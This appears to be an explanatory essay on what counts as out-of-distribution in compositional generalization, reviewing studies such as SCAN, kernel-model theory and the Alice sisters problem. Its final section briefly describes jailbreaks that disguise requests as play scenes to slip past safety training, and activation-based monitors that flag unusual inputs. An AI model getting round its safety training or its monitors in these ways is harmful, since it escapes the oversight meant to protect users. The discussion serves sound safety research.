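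### More combinations than any corpus can hold

Lake and Baroni note that most sentences, and even most sequences of words, occur only once in a large corpus, so a translation system constantly has to handle new sentences. The counting argument behind Skill-Mix is similar but concerns sets of skills. Even a much larger web corpus will leave some sentences and sets of skills unseen.

But the argument shows only that some combinations are absent from the training data. A newspaper sentence can be absent and still be in-distribution, because it resembles the newspaper sentences the model was trained on. The argument also doesn't apply to a small artificial language such as SCAN, since a single web page could list all its commands.

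Whether a combination counts as out-of-distribution just because it is absent from the training data is partly a matter of convention, as it was for withheld pairs of colours and shapes. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls a new combination "in-domain" if the model has seen each function applied to the same inputs before, and "out-of-distribution" only if at least one of these steps is new.

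### "Jump twice" in words and in rules

In SCAN's "jump" split, the phrase "jump twice" never occurs in training. But if we replace each verb with the word "verb", then "verb twice" occurs often in training. In that sense the training and test data are similar, and Lake and Baroni remarked that the rules behind them are similar too.

They acknowledge that one could read their networks' failure as a trivial confirmation that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They think the failure is more significant than that, because people who have learned a rule can apply it to new cases even when the surface statistics differ.

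A command from the length split is new at a more abstract level. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" requires 25 actions, but the training answers have at most 22. Replacing the verbs with other action verbs doesn't change the length, so "run around left twice and look opposite right thrice" also requires 25. The rules are familiar, but the training set joins these two patterns of modifiers only when at least one verb is "turn", which makes the answer shorter.

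This view explains why researchers can disagree without either side being wrong. But it becomes circular if we call an item in-distribution whenever a model gets it right, on the grounds that the model must have found the rule. The label then no longer explains anything. To avoid this, researchers have to fix the level of description before the test, as Keysers and colleagues did with the compounds in CFQ.

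### Absent, improbable or different in structure

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for at least three properties that don't always occur together. A combination may be absent from the training data, be much rarer than other combinations of its kind, or have a structure that the training data lack.

| Test item and training data | Absent | Improbable | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new newspaper sentence, after a million others | yes | no | no |
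| A pair of objects that appears in a few images out of millions | no | yes | no |
| "The cake on the table burned", after the COGS training set | yes | yes | yes |
| The same sentence, after a large web corpus | perhaps | no | no |

A search like the one used for the CLIP study can address the first column, but the other two require deciding what counts as the same kind of combination or structure.

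Chang and colleagues show why rarity can matter even when a combination is not strictly out-of-distribution. They studied tasks in which a model predicts one symbol from several others. Suppose the model has seen that AB and CD lead to the same answer when E follows, and that ABF gives 8. It can then infer that CDF gives 8, provided it treats AB and CD as interchangeable. They define the *coverage* of the training data as the set of inputs that a learner can reach through such substitutions.

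Chang and colleagues trained a Transformer from scratch on a task with 50 symbols, using random mappings to leave no other regularities to exploit. With 5,000 training examples, every in-domain test item was reachable if a single shared context counted as enough evidence. In practice, one shared context was not enough. Even with 10,000 examples, the model learned items with more shared contexts much faster, and accuracy on items with few still lagged after long training. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%. They suggest that rare combinations in real data are technically in-distribution but, for practical purposes, outside the coverage.

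### A new sequence with a familiar result

A sequence of operations may do nothing new even if it is absent from the training data. Pruthi and colleagues give an example with three operations on a string of letters. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order. A model could be trained on filter, then mode, then sort, and tested on mode, then sort, then filter.

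For "banana", the trained sequence gives "aaa", then "a", then "a", while the test sequence gives "a" at every step. The two always agree if the most frequent letter is a vowel, so on these strings the test sequence is a new list of operations that computes the same function as the trained one. Otherwise, they can differ. For "bubble", the trained sequence gives "e" (the alphabet breaks the tie between "u" and "e"), while the test sequence finds "b" and then removes it.

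Pruthi and colleagues grouped sequences of six operations that gave the same output for at least some inputs, then varied how many test sequences had a relative from the same group in training. Small Transformers trained to give only the final answer scored close to zero when no test sequence had a relative in training and roughly 80% when all did. The result depends on counting weakly similar sequences as related. When two sequences had to agree on 95% of inputs to count, accuracy was 84% even on test sequences with no relative in training by that definition.

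They conclude that a test combination is truly out-of-distribution only if it produces a new mapping from inputs to outputs. This standard is useful for models that answer directly. It matters less for models that write out each step, because their performance depends on whether the individual steps are familiar, as in Liang and colleagues' bound.

The effect also appeared in a pretrained model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem. With the same number of training examples, accuracy rose substantially when the training set contained other programs for the same problem and only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The programs also differed in length and structure, so shared functions may not explain the whole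 gain.

### What a sum of familiar parts can do

Two tests can be equally new by every measure above and still differ in whether a given learner can solve them. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove this for *kernel models*, which make predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. They assume that this similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. For an input with parts a and b, the model's output is then

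trained pair: f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b),
new pair: f₁(a) + f₂(b).

The term f₁₂ lets the model memorize anything about a trained pair. A new pair has no such term, so the model can only add up the values of the individual parts. For a new combination of three or more parts, it can also add values for smaller combinations that occurred in training.

If each symbol stands for a hidden number and the task is to give the sum, the model needs only the right number for each symbol. A number for each item is also enough for ordering. If A ranks above B and B above C, the model can give each item a rank and subtract the ranks to work out that A ranks above C.

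It is not enough for equivalence. Suppose training shows that A = B, B = C, D = E, E = F and B ≠ E. It follows that A = C, D = F, A ≠ F and D ≠ C. Let a positive output mean "equal" and a negative one "not equal". The model then needs

f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0,
f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the sum of all four values is positive, but adding those in the second line shows that it is negative. No values can satisfy both lines, no matter how many examples of other pairs the model has seen.

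Even on addition, the model may not find the right values. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a *memorization leak*, in which a term specific to each pair accounts for part of the training answers and is missing for new pairs. In one example, the symbols stand for −4 to 4, and every training pair includes a 0. When 20% of the representation's emphasis is on the pair as a whole, the model's answers for new pairs are two thirds of the correct size, so it gives 4 for 4 + 2. Training on more rows and columns of the addition table reduces the error.

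Another problem is a *shortcut*. In this task, the model sees two pictures, each from class 1 or class 2, and a context that determines which picture to follow. The table gives the correct answers:

| Classes of the two pictures | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1 (withheld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A: follow the first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Context B: follow the second | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

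A model can fit all six trained cases by memorizing two of them and answering 1 in context A and 2 in context B for the other four. That model gets both withheld cases wrong.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested three kinds of deep image network on such tasks. The networks also underestimated new sums. They did worse than chance when the training data left out the whole last column of the table, but better than chance when it left out only some of the picture categories in that column. These networks are not kernel models, so the theory describes their tendencies but does not strictly limit what they can do. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test language models, and they expect that other ways of learning could overcome the restriction.

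### Wrong answers to familiar questions

A model's failure on a problem does not necessarily mean that the problem was new to it. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. They asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They changed only the numbers, none of which was above 7, yet GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

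The models could handle the separate operations. They answered similar questions about how many siblings Alice has or how many girls are in the family, and changing the numbers made little difference. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models failed to recognize that each version of the problem has the same structure.

Every version had the same structure, so structure can't explain these swings. Some pairs of numbers may be less common in such puzzles on the web, so the failures could still be due to improbability. Nezhurina and colleagues did not count how often each pair appears there, and without that count, a wrong answer is no reason to call one version out-of-distribution and another in-distribution.

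Models trained to reason at length did better on average, but the accuracy of many still varied. DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder math problems. The accuracy of two of the strongest models, o1-preview and o3-mini, varied only slightly. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

Success can also be misleading if the model saw the problem in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the original problem almost perfectly but often failed on a similar one about Alice and Bob that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. They reproduced the pattern by fine-tuning a Llama model on the original, but it is uncertain whether Claude had trained on it, because Claude came out only a month after the problem did.

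Dhar and colleagues' own experiments also show that a model can get worse at handling phrases that are no newer to it than before. One task asks whether a sentence still holds when an adjective is added, as in "The runner set a new record". LLaMA-2-7B scored 78 out of 100 before training to follow instructions and 18 afterwards, although information about the right answers was still detectable in its internal states. The score of 78 may not reflect much skill, however, because three other models all scored exactly 78.49, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question.

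### Trained behaviour in new mixtures of circumstances

For AI alignment, the corresponding question is whether behaviour a model learned in training under familiar circumstances will persist when those circumstances are combined in a new way. For example, a model might be honest under time pressure and honest when it controls a budget, but nobody may have tested it under both conditions at once. Little work seems to use compositional tests as direct evidence on this question, and the closest arguments concern out-of-distribution inputs in general.

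*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) argues that deployed models will inevitably meet out-of-distribution inputs and may then behave in unexpected and sometimes harmful ways. It also says that training on web data has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution. It proposes detecting unusual inputs with a small additional model that monitors how the main model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. *At the Edge of Understanding* treats jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as one form of out-of-distribution input.

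Whether a jailbreak is out-of-distribution depends on which stage of training it is compared with. A request disguised as a scene from a play may resemble a lot of web text but nothing in the much smaller set of safety-training examples. The model could then have the skills to carry out the request without having learned to refuse it in that form.

In the context task, a network can give the right answer in every trained combination by relying on a shortcut, then give the wrong one in a new combination of the same parts. Testing each circumstance separately would not reveal the shortcut, which is a reason to test mixtures of circumstances directly. However, we can't infer from small image networks how often large language models have this problem.

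Detecting unusual inputs would solve only part of the problem. A detector is unlikely to flag an ordinary question about Alice's family, even if the model would get it wrong. It may also flag inputs the model can handle. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 65% of the items in one set classed as out-of-distribution.
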